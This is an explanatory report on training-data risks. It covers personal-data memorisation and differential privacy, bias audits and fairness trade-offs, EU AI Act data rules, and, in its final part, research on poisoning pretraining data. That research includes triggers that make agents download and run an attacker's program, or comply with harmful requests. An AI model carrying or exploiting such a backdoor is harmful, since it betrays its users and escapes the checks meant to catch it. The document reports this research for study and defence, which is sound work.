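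Audits of text corpora have mostly counted the personal information that pattern matching can find. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) searched several corpora for e-mail addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses, and acknowledged that these were only a small proportion of the personal information there. The developers of Dolma, the corpus behind the first OLMo models, filtered it with the same study's detectors. Subramani and colleagues later found that almost none of the text those detectors matched as telephone numbers in the Pile was real telephone numbers. So a developer's statement that it filtered personal information means little without error rates for each type of information.

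### Duplicates, and the effects of removing records

Repeated passages are easier to extract from a model because each repetition makes the model more likely to produce them. Removing copies therefore reduces the risk even if nobody recognises the personal information. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that duplication strongly increases memorisation. Exact deduplication cut the Olmo 3 web pool to a third of its original size, but the pipeline also repeated its highest-scoring documents, which undid some of that protection.

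Deduplication also misses details that recur in different documents. A telephone number at the bottom of a thousand messages will usually survive, because the messages differ and the signature is too short to count as a repeated passage. *Hubble* (2025), a set of models built for studying memorisation, supports two further measures. Dilution makes sensitive text a smaller share of a larger corpus, and ordering puts it early in training so that the model has time to forget it. *Hubble* also warns that measures such as dilution may not remove every privacy concern.

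Borkar and colleagues found that a later stage of training can make personal information from an earlier stage extractable, even if tests at the time found nothing. They inserted real e-mail addresses into Wikipedia articles, each address only once, and trained existing models further on the result. They identified 177 addresses that they could not extract at first but could extract after the model had trained on other text. When they removed later text containing the same names and repeated the training, all but 10 of these addresses stopped appearing.

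In another experiment, the researchers trained ten models on increasing shares of the addresses and sent each the same 25,000 prompts. They extracted 57 addresses from the model trained on half of them and 283 from the model trained on all of them. Adding addresses also made those already in the training data easier to extract. Of the tenth that every model had seen, the researchers extracted up to about 7.5 times as many when the training data also included the other nine tenths.

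Removing records can expose people too. The researchers extracted addresses from a model, deleted them from the data, retrained the model and repeated the same prompts. New addresses appeared, and the prompts stopped producing more only after four rounds. Retraining without deleting anything exposed fewer addresses, so chance does not explain the effect. The newly exposed addresses had been close to extractable from the start, because the original model already assigned them unusually high probabilities.

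Training on half as many addresses cut extraction by about 80%, which is still a good argument for filtering out personal data broadly before training. It is risky to delete only the records that someone has complained about or extracted, and then assume that everyone else is as safe as before. A developer who retrains after a deletion request should also test whether the remaining records can be extracted from the new model.

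### Differential privacy

Filters protect only the items they recognise. Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect a model, whether or not anyone has noticed that the record is personal. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

for every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and for every set $S$ of possible results. The probabilities come from random choices during training. $S$ could be, for example, all models that recite a certain telephone number. A small $\varepsilon$ means that including the record hardly changes the chance of getting such a model, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions.

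When Google released VaultGemma in September 2025, it was the largest openly released model trained from the start with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports one billion parameters, $\varepsilon\le 2$ and $\delta\le 1.1\times10^{-10}$. Since $e^2$ is about 7.4, a telephone number that the model would produce by chance once in a billion attempts can appear at most about 7.5 times in a billion if one training record contains it.

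Ordinary training averages the adjustments suggested by a batch of examples. The private version, DP-SGD, changes this in two ways. It first computes the adjustment $g_i$ for each example separately and shrinks any that is longer than a limit $C$, which is called clipping. It then adds random noise to the sum before dividing by the batch size $B$:

$$\bar g=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i g_i\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right)$$

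Clipping limits how far any one example can move the model, and the noise hides whether that example contributed at all. Each update gives up some privacy, and accounting software calculates the total loss over the run. Larger batches help because the procedure adds noise once per batch, so each example's share of the noise is smaller. VaultGemma was trained for 100,000 updates on batches of about 518,000 sequences, using 2,048 of Google's specialised chips.

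The developers then tested the model for memorisation on about a million training passages, giving it 50 tokens of each and comparing the next 50 it generated with the original text. They detected no memorisation, even when they counted continuations that differed from the original by up to 10%. Every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison showed some memorisation. The table shows how much capability VaultGemma lost because of its privacy protection, with scores in per cent.

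| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a plausible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues compare VaultGemma's usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Privacy may not account for the whole gap with Gemma 3, which also used a newer training recipe. The large drop on trivia makes sense, though, because the procedure limits what the model learns from a detail that appears on only one page, whether that detail is private or just obscure. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) examines a related trade-off between privacy and hallucination (confident false statements).

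Developers can save money by using differential privacy only in fine-tuning. That protects the fine-tuning data but not anything the model memorised in pretraining, so calling such a model private can mislead people.

VaultGemma's guarantee applies to a sequence of 1,024 tokens, but a person's details may appear in many sequences. If they appear in $k$ sequences, the general bound for that person weakens from $\varepsilon$ to $k\varepsilon$, and $\delta$ also grows. The factor of 7.4 becomes about 55 with two sequences and about 1.2 million with seven. Seven is realistic because Google's data mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and each repeated sequence counts as a separate record under the guarantee. A model may memorise far less than these worst-case limits allow, but the guarantee itself provides practically no protection for a person mentioned on a hundred pages.

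A stronger guarantee would treat everything about one person as a single record. A company could do this with data from its own users' accounts, but web pages aren't labelled with the people they describe, and one page may describe several people. Google also filtered certain personal information out of VaultGemma's training data. This matters most for people whose details appear often, because the mathematical guarantee protects them least.

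## Measuring and correcting bias in training data

Bias is harder to detect one page at a time than telephone numbers are, because it is usually a property of the whole dataset. One article about a male engineer is not a problem, but a model trained on a million of them, and on very few about female engineers, will learn that engineers are men. Developers therefore have to measure the data in bulk. They also have to decide what unbiased data would look like, and people disagree about that.

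### Four sources of bias

Some groups barely appear in the training data. A face recogniser trained mostly on pictures of White men will make more mistakes with everyone else. Adding pictures of the underrepresented groups usually helps.

Other groups appear often, but mostly in one role. A corpus may mention women as often as men and still pair "nurse" with "she" nearly every time. Adding more text of the same kind strengthens this association.

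Bias can also come from the people who label the examples. If supervisors rate women's work below equally good work by men, a hiring model that learns from those ratings will do the same. The preference pairs used in post-training are labels too. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) notes that preference training can reduce a model's bias or add the annotators' biases.

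Sometimes the labels are accurate but measure the wrong thing. Developers can rarely measure exactly what they want to predict, so they choose a substitute, or proxy. Police records, for instance, cover only the crimes that police detect, and police detect more crimes where they patrol more.

### Health costs as a proxy for health

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a proxy that affected millions of patients. US health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose people for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th for enrolment. The developers had left race out of the inputs.

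The researchers obtained scores and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large hospital. Counting the patients in each group would not have revealed a problem, because Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold. The scores also predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, a year of care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

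But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile they had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients, and their test results showed more severe diabetes, kidney disease and anaemia. The algorithm predicted medical spending, and Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of illnesses. An algorithm that predicts spending accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including barriers to getting care and lower trust in the health system.

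To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatic group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real algorithm would probably raise the share less, because the simulation used illnesses from the year that the scores were supposed to predict. The researchers also trained three models that differed only in their target. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

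| Target | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The Black share of the group nearly doubles between the first target and the last, though all three targets look defensible. Doctors corrected little of the original algorithm's bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients predicted to have the most illnesses at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

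The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758, with the same patients, inputs and training process.

### What audits can detect

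Developers have four main ways to look for these faults.

| Audit | What developers compare | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group counts | Each group's share of the data with its share of the people the model will serve | Missing groups | Stereotypes, biased labels and bad proxies |
| Co-occurrence | How often words for different groups appear near particular jobs or traits | Skewed descriptions | Whether the text endorses the link or criticises it |
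| Error rates by group | The model's mistakes on each group in a test set | Poor performance, whatever the cause | Faults in the test labels themselves |
| Label checks | Labels with a second opinion or an independent measurement | Biased labelling and bad proxies | Biases that both sources share |

Counting the records for each group is simple when each record describes one person and includes that person's group. Web pages rarely state who wrote them, so developers of language models count substitutes such as pronouns, names, dialect and the website's country. Any mistakes by the tool that assigns the groups carry over into these counts.

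A common measure of co-occurrence is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y)=\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)P(y)}$$

Here $P(x,y)$ is the probability that two words appear together, and $P(x)P(y)$ is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. A PMI of zero means no association, and a positive value means the words appear together more often than by chance. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used PMI to compare stereotyped word pairs with their opposites, such as a nationality paired with "lazy" and with "diligent".

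The cost algorithm would have passed an audit of error rates by race, because its predictions of cost were about equally accurate for both groups. Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the fault with a label check, comparing the algorithm's scores with diagnoses and laboratory results, which its developers had not used as the target. This kind of check takes the most work, because someone has to know the field well enough to suspect the proxy and then find a better measurement.

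### Reweighing

Once an audit has found a skew, the simplest correction is to give some records more weight than others. Suppose an employer's records cover 100 applicants, 60 men and 40 women. The employer hired 30 of the men (50%) and 10 of the women (25%). A model trained on these records will tend to favour men.

Reweighing gives every record with group $a$ and outcome $y$ the weight

$$w(a,y)=\frac{P(a)P(y)}{P(a,y)}.$$

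The numerator is the expected share of such records if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is their actual share. Women are 40% of the applicants and 40% of all applicants were hired, so the expected share of hired women is 16% of the records. Their actual share is only 10%, so each of their records gets a weight of 1.6.

| Records | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
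| Hired men | 30 | 24 | 0.8 |
| Rejected men | 30 | 36 | 1.2 |
| Hired women | 10 | 16 | 1.6 |
| Rejected women | 30 | 24 | 0.8 |

During training, the software multiplies each record's influence on the model by its weight. The weighted data then contains 24 hires among 60 men and 16 among 40 women, so both hiring rates are 40%. The weight is the inverse of the fraction inside the PMI formula, so reweighing brings the PMI between group and outcome to zero without changing any record.

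Reweighting has limits, though. Ten hired women now count as 16, so one mistaken or unusual record among them has more influence on the model. A qualified woman whom the employer wrongly rejected is still labelled "rejected". The weights also equalise hiring rates only in the data, which doesn't guarantee equal rates in the model's decisions.

Reweighing by race and cost would not have fixed the health algorithm and might have made it worse. Black patients in the sample had higher average costs than White patients ($8,442 against $7,540) because they were much sicker. If they were also overrepresented among high-cost patients, as seems likely, the formula would have reduced the weight of high-cost Black patients' records.

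### Changing the examples or the training objective

A developer can also balance the data by collecting more examples from a scarce group or using fewer from a common one. For text, a developer can instead create counterfactual data, using software to replace words for one group with words for another. A sentence about a surgeon and "his" patients becomes one about a surgeon and "her" patients. In English, "his" can become either "her" or "hers", and Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, used a program that analyses grammar to choose between them. Careless swaps can also create falsehoods, for example in a biography or a medical text about pregnancy.

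Another option leaves the data alone and trains for the worst-off group. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a group that supplies 2% of the examples has little influence on the result. The alternative is to minimise the error of whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{g}L_g(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $L_g$ for its average error on group $g$. In practice, the software measures each group's error during training and gives more weight to the group with the highest error. This requires group labels for the training examples. The method can also fail when one group's target labels are unreliable, because training will keep concentrating on errors that no model could remove.

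Adversarial debiasing uses a second model, which tries to guess a protected attribute, such as sex, from the main model's predictions or internal calculations. The second model trains to guess well. The main model trains to do its own task while making those guesses fail:

$$\min_{\text{main}}\max_{\text{guesser}}\left(L_{\text{task}}-\lambda L_{\text{guess}}\right)$$

The developer sets $\lambda$ to control how much task performance to give up. Despite the name, this differs from adversarial training, in which the model learns from manipulated inputs. If the guesser fails, the information may be gone, or a stronger guesser might still find it. A careful developer therefore trains a new guesser afterwards to check.

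None of these methods repairs a bad proxy. Obermeyer and colleagues argue that the health algorithm didn't need techniques that remove the statistical link between inputs and race, because the fault was in the labels.

### Why fairness measures conflict

Reweighing aims for equal selection rates, but fairness can also mean that a model makes mistakes equally often in each group, or that a given score means the same thing for everyone. In 2016, the last two definitions led to conflicting judgements of COMPAS, software that US courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of White defendants as higher risk. Northpointe, the company that sold the software, replied that a given score corresponded to about the same chance of reoffending in both groups.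 Both claims can be true, as simple arithmetic shows.

Suppose a model selects people for extra care from two groups of 100. In group A, 50 people need the care, and in group B, 20 do.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Need care, selected | 40 | 16 |
| Need care, missed | 10 | 4 |
| Don't need care, selected | 10 | 4 |
| Don't need care, not selected | 40 | 76 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
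| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Share selected | 50% | 20% |

The model is equally precise in both groups and finds the same share of the people who need care. Yet healthy people in group A are four times as likely to be among those it selects, and the selection rates differ as well. If $p$ is the share of a group that needs care, $v$ the precision and $r$ the recall, then

$$\text{false positive rate}=r\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

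When $v$ and $r$ are the same for both groups but $p$ is not, the false positive rates must differ, unless the model selects no healthy people or finds nobody who needs care. A developer could equalise the false positive rates, but only by giving up equal precision or equal recall. Better engineering can reduce all the errors, but it can't remove this conflict as long as some remain. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result for risk scores in 2016.

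So the choice of measure should depend on what a mistake does to people. In a court, a false positive may keep someone in jail, which is a good reason to give false positive rates a lot of weight. In a care programme, the worse mistake is to overlook a sick person, so Obermeyer and colleagues compared how ill patients with the same score were. They also showed that agreeing on a measure isn't enough, since the algorithm met their standard when they applied it to cost but failed it badly when they applied it to health. Likewise, if the value of $p$ comes from arrest records, a difference between groups may partly reflect where the police looked.

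### Filters that remove minority text

Filters used to clean a corpus can add bias. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues found that C4's banned-word list had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6% of those in White-aligned English. Pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people were also especially likely to be removed, including some that were neither sexual nor offensive. An automatic tool assigned the dialects, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but classification errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

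Quality classifiers can have a similar effect because they give higher scores to text that resembles their examples of good writing. In 2022, Gururangan and colleagues tested a filter like the one OpenAI used for GPT-3 on American high-school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to those from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas.

Both results concern older filters, and newer pipelines often avoid rejecting a page over a single word. But removal counts like those for Olmo 3 are broken down by processing step, not by dialect or group, so they can't show whether the problem persists. A developer could find out by running each filter on samples of text by and about different groups and comparing the removal rates. Switching the filters off is a poor solution because they also remove abuse aimed at the same minorities.

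### Does changing pretraining data change the model?

Nadkarni and colleagues tested directly whether word patterns in training data cause gender bias. They took early checkpoints (saved copies of a partly trained model) of the one-billion- and seven-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2. In the next batch of training data, they found documents that mentioned professions for which the model showed bias. They replaced the pronouns that fitted the stereotype with the opposite ones and repeated that part of the training with the edited documents.

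The researchers gave the models sentences with two professions and a pronoun, and asked which person the pronoun referred to. They measured how much more accurate each model was when the answer fitted a stereotype. Swapping pronouns in the training text reduced this gap in both models, for stereotypically male and stereotypically female professions. Comparison runs on the original text make it fairly clear that the swapped pronouns were responsible. But the larger model trained on the edited text for only 150 steps and the smaller one for 500, and the researchers did not follow the change through the rest of training.

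Yahia and colleagues studied the whole training process, mostly by observation. They tested over 780 checkpoints on two sets of sentence pairs, in which one sentence fits a stereotype and the other contradicts it. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the score rose most sharply within the first 7% of pretraining and then stayed fairly level, even through post-training. From step 2,000 onwards, the models' preferences correlated with the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the same words in their training data.

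Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, reached a similar conclusion about cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists study in people. They fine-tuned different pretrained models on each other's instruction data, and the models overwhelmingly kept their biases from pretraining. Both studies recommend tackling bias during pretraining.

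It is much less clear what a developer should change. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 one-billion-parameter models that differed only in their pretraining data. Removing Reddit text brought gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but moved race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the top 10% of documents by quality raised one test's bias score by 3.7 percentage points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 points for another. Mixing two corpora in a 3:1 ratio produced a higher bias score than either corpus alone.

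Some of these differences may be due to chance. In the same study, ten smaller models trained on identical data with different random starting points had overall scores up to 3.94 points apart on one test, and scores for bias about physical appearance up to 19.44 points apart. With only one model per data recipe, a change of two or three points is weak evidence that the recipe caused it.

The scores also measure the probability a model assigns to sentences, not how an assistant responds to its users. Post-training might teach an assistant to answer "unknown" when a question lacks the necessary information, yet hardly change the probability it assigns to the stereotyped sentence. Yahia and colleagues tested no model above 13 billion parameters, and neither they nor Nadkarni and colleagues traced the effect of a deliberate change in pretraining data on a deployed product. Biderman and colleagues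 say that the field lacks studies connecting imbalances in data to bias in models across all stages of training. They ask, for example, what proportion of women the training data should contain for a model to match official US employment statistics, which nobody can yet calculate.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, makes some of these audits a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 10*, the current text of the Act's data-governance rules, requires developers to keep track of where data came from and how people labelled and cleaned it. They must look for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them. The data must suit the place and setting where the system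 will operate, and must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

Article 10 further requires developers to address their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". This duty most directly addresses the fault in the health algorithm. A developer who had to write down the assumption that spending measures medical need would at least have given an auditor a claim to test. The article does not choose between fairness measures or set a numerical limit for any of them. It applies to high-risk systems, not to every general-purpose language model.

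Checking for racial bias usually requires data on race, which EU privacy law treats as a special category, along with data on health, religion and political opinions. The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use such data for bias checks. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It moved this permission from Article 10 to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The extension doesn't oblige anyone to check for bias.

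The organisation must still show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must restrict access to the personal data and its reuse, and apply protections such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. It must also record why the processing was necessary. In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies asked for strict necessity, a narrow scope and strong safeguards, according to the National Law Review. The final text requires the processing to be "strictly necessary".

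One condition bars other parties from receiving or accessing the data. This protects the people concerned, but it could make independent audits harder. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the bias only because a hospital let them link scores to patients' self-reported race.

A different provision, the European Commission's *Article 15*, covers manipulated data and inputs. It requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. "Where appropriate", developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components and adversarial examples. If a system keeps learning after release, they must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become new training data. The article does not prescribe a particular defence or set a maximum attack success rate. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity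 in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal problems and shortcomings in this article and in the corresponding rules for general-purpose models.

The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Omnibus left the wording of Article 15 unchanged. However, the Omnibus added a cross-reference to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. A high-risk system that meets that law's essential requirements counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that its official declaration of conformity covers them.

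The larger change delays the duties in Articles 10 and 15, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, because the technical standards that would explain how to comply were late. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. Developers can already use sensitive data under Article 4a to prepare.

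## How little poisoned data it takes to plant a backdoor

How hard it is to meet Article 15's requirement on data poisoning depends largely on how much poisoned data an attacker needs. Early researchers hardly considered this question. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built a classifier for US street signs that read a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a particular sticker on it, and otherwise performed normally. But they assumed the attacker was someone paid to train the model, who could alter as much of the data as they liked. An attacker who plants text on the web controls only a tiny part of a language model's training data.

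### The same 250 documents at every size

Until 2025, researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to poison a certain percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, to plant a backdoor. That would make large models fairly safe, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to poison more of it.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption in a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes with half and with double the amount of clean text. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, 72 in total.

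The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. To measure gibberish, the researchers used perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. If a model assigns probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th of $n$ tokens, the perplexity of the text is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right).$$

A perplexity of 50 means each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. The researchers compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

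With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. The table shows how small a share of the training data 250 documents were, and how many an attacker would have needed if the threshold were 0.1%. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
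|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

Souly and colleagues suggest that two effects of model size roughly cancel out. A larger model sees more clean text, which dilutes the poison, but it also needs fewer examples to learn.

The pattern also appeared with a different backdoor. The researchers took a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued its training on data that trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. Each poisoned example was less effective when many were in the same training batch, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate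 updates to learn the behaviour.

The researchers found a similar result when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a more dangerous behaviour, complying with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed the attack success rate for a given number of poisoned examples. They saw the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. This attack requires access to the fine-tuning data.

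These results do not show that 250 web pages could compromise a commercial assistant. UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* mentions that a backdoor could leak sensitive data, but the backdoors in the pretraining experiments only made models produce gibberish or switch language. Anthropic acknowledged that the pattern might not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. The 72 models also had no realistic post-training and were trained on little clean text by current standards. Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the largest model in the study.

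### Agents that run an attacker's program

A year later, some of the same researchers tested a backdoor that a criminal would want, one meant to make an AI agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, with poisoned data mixed in. They then turned each model into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer. This post-training used only clean data and followed the outline of the Olmo 3 recipe, with fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

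The researchers tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was a kind of file path that could occur naturally on a particular company's computers, so an employee's own request might set off the backdoor. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over three training runs, when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned.

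| Parameters | File path, 32 tries | File path, one try | Rare string, 32 tries | Rare string, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The study's headline figure of roughly 92%, in the first column of results, is the share of prompts for which the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries. Hu and colleagues argue that this measure suits an agent with many users, since the attacker may need only one success. For someone who makes a single request, the relevant figure is the one-try rate, which is still about 50% for the largest model.

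The two measures also show that some prompts were much more vulnerable than others. If every try had the same 10.9% chance of success, 32 tries would produce at least one success 97.5% of the time, but the measured rate for that model size was 51.9%. Part of the gap comes from differences between training runs, whose 32-try rates ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

Success rose with model size for both triggers. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but three small model sizes are weak evidence for that. The kind of poisoned document also mattered a great deal. The table covers the more effective of two kinds, and with the other, the 4-billion-parameter model's 32-try rate for the file path was only 3.2%. The amount of poison alone is therefore a poor guide to how likely an attack is to work.

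Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. On command-line tasks after post-training, the poisoned models chose the right first word of the command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model, and never issued the malicious command. On versions of the attack prompts without the trigger, they issued it in at most 0.06% of tries. Clean models never issued it, even with the trigger, so it is very likely that the poisoned data caused this behaviour. Post-training on clean data did little to remove the backdoor, much as in the earlier *Sleeper Agents* experiments.

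### How much poison the agent backdoor needed

In this study, 0.1% of the training data was about half a million documents. The researchers also tried smaller amounts, but had the resources for only one training run at each. For the largest model and the rare-string trigger, the 32-try success rate fell from 20.0% with the full 0.1% to 0.8% with 50,000 poisoned documents. With 2,500 documents it was 1.4% (14 prompts in 1,000), and the one-try rate was 0.07%. The rise between the two smaller amounts is probably due to chance.

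With 250 documents, the agent backdoor failed in all five runs, including one with the largest model. This doesn't contradict the result of Souly and colleagues, because running a specific command is harder to learn than producing gibberish, and the agents went through post-training. The agent experiment's documents were also much shorter, averaging about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained about an eighth as much text as 250 of Souly's.

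It does mean that 250 documents is not a general threshold. It isn't even clear that the agent backdoor takes a constant number of documents across model sizes. When each model trained on an amount of text suited to its size, 50,000 poisoned documents gave 32-try success rates of 0.6% for the smallest model and 20.8% for the middle one. The largest model's rate with 50,000 documents was the 0.8% above. Neither the number of documents nor their share of the data explains this pattern, which may be mostly noise because each result comes from a single run.

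Whether an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed share of the data matters a lot for defenders. If an attacker needs 0.1% of the data, poisoning a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens would take nearly 30 million documents of that length. If half a million would be enough at any scale, a determined group might manage it. Hu and colleagues kept the corpus at 100 billion tokens in their main experiments, so they can't tell which is true.

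### False claims without a trigger

Poisoned data can also teach a model falsehoods that it repeats to all users, without a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to make harmful medical errors, yet they scored as well as clean models on the usual medical benchmarks. A patient asking such a model an ordinary question might get a wrong answer.

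Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted a milder falsehood, that one of two competing companies was better. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters and measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a sentence favouring the promoted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. In the largest model, poison making up 0.001% of the tokens raised this rate from 52.5% to 63.7%, and a hundred times as much poison raised it only to 71.5%.

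Fine-tuning the models on clean conversations removed much of the effect. At the highest dose, the smallest model (65 million parameters) kept about 40% of the added preference and the largest about 14%. In the agent study, by contrast, larger models kept more of what they had learned from the poisoned data. One possible reason is that clean conversations can correct a general preference but never include a backdoor's trigger, so training on them does little to remove the triggered response. Nobody has tested that explanation by comparing the two kinds of poison directly, and the models in the two studies also differed in size and training.

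### Getting the poison into a corpus

In all these experiments, the researchers added the poisoned data themselves. A real attacker has to get it into the training data from outside, which Anthropic considers a bigger obstacle than the number of documents needed.

Graf and colleagues estimated how often an attacker could plant text in training data through one route, comments on other people's web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. They then replaced existing comments in saved copies of the pages with their own text and ran the copies through extraction and filtering tools from the Olmo 3 pipeline. Overall, about 0.13% of pages could carry a planted comment into the final corpus. By comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in the Olmo 3 data.

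To get 250 comments into the corpus at that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, of which about 6,500 would have comment sections. Automated spammers can manage that. But the comments averaged fewer than 40 words, far shorter than the documents in the 250-document experiment, so 250 of them might not be enough. Getting half a million into the corpus would require successfully posting roughly 13 million, which site owners and crawl operators would be much more likely to notice.

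These are estimates for one pipeline. The researchers posted nothing on live websites, to avoid harming anyone, so they did not measure how many comments a site's moderators or spam filters would have blocked. They also tried advertisements, which failed because their text doesn't appear in the saved page.

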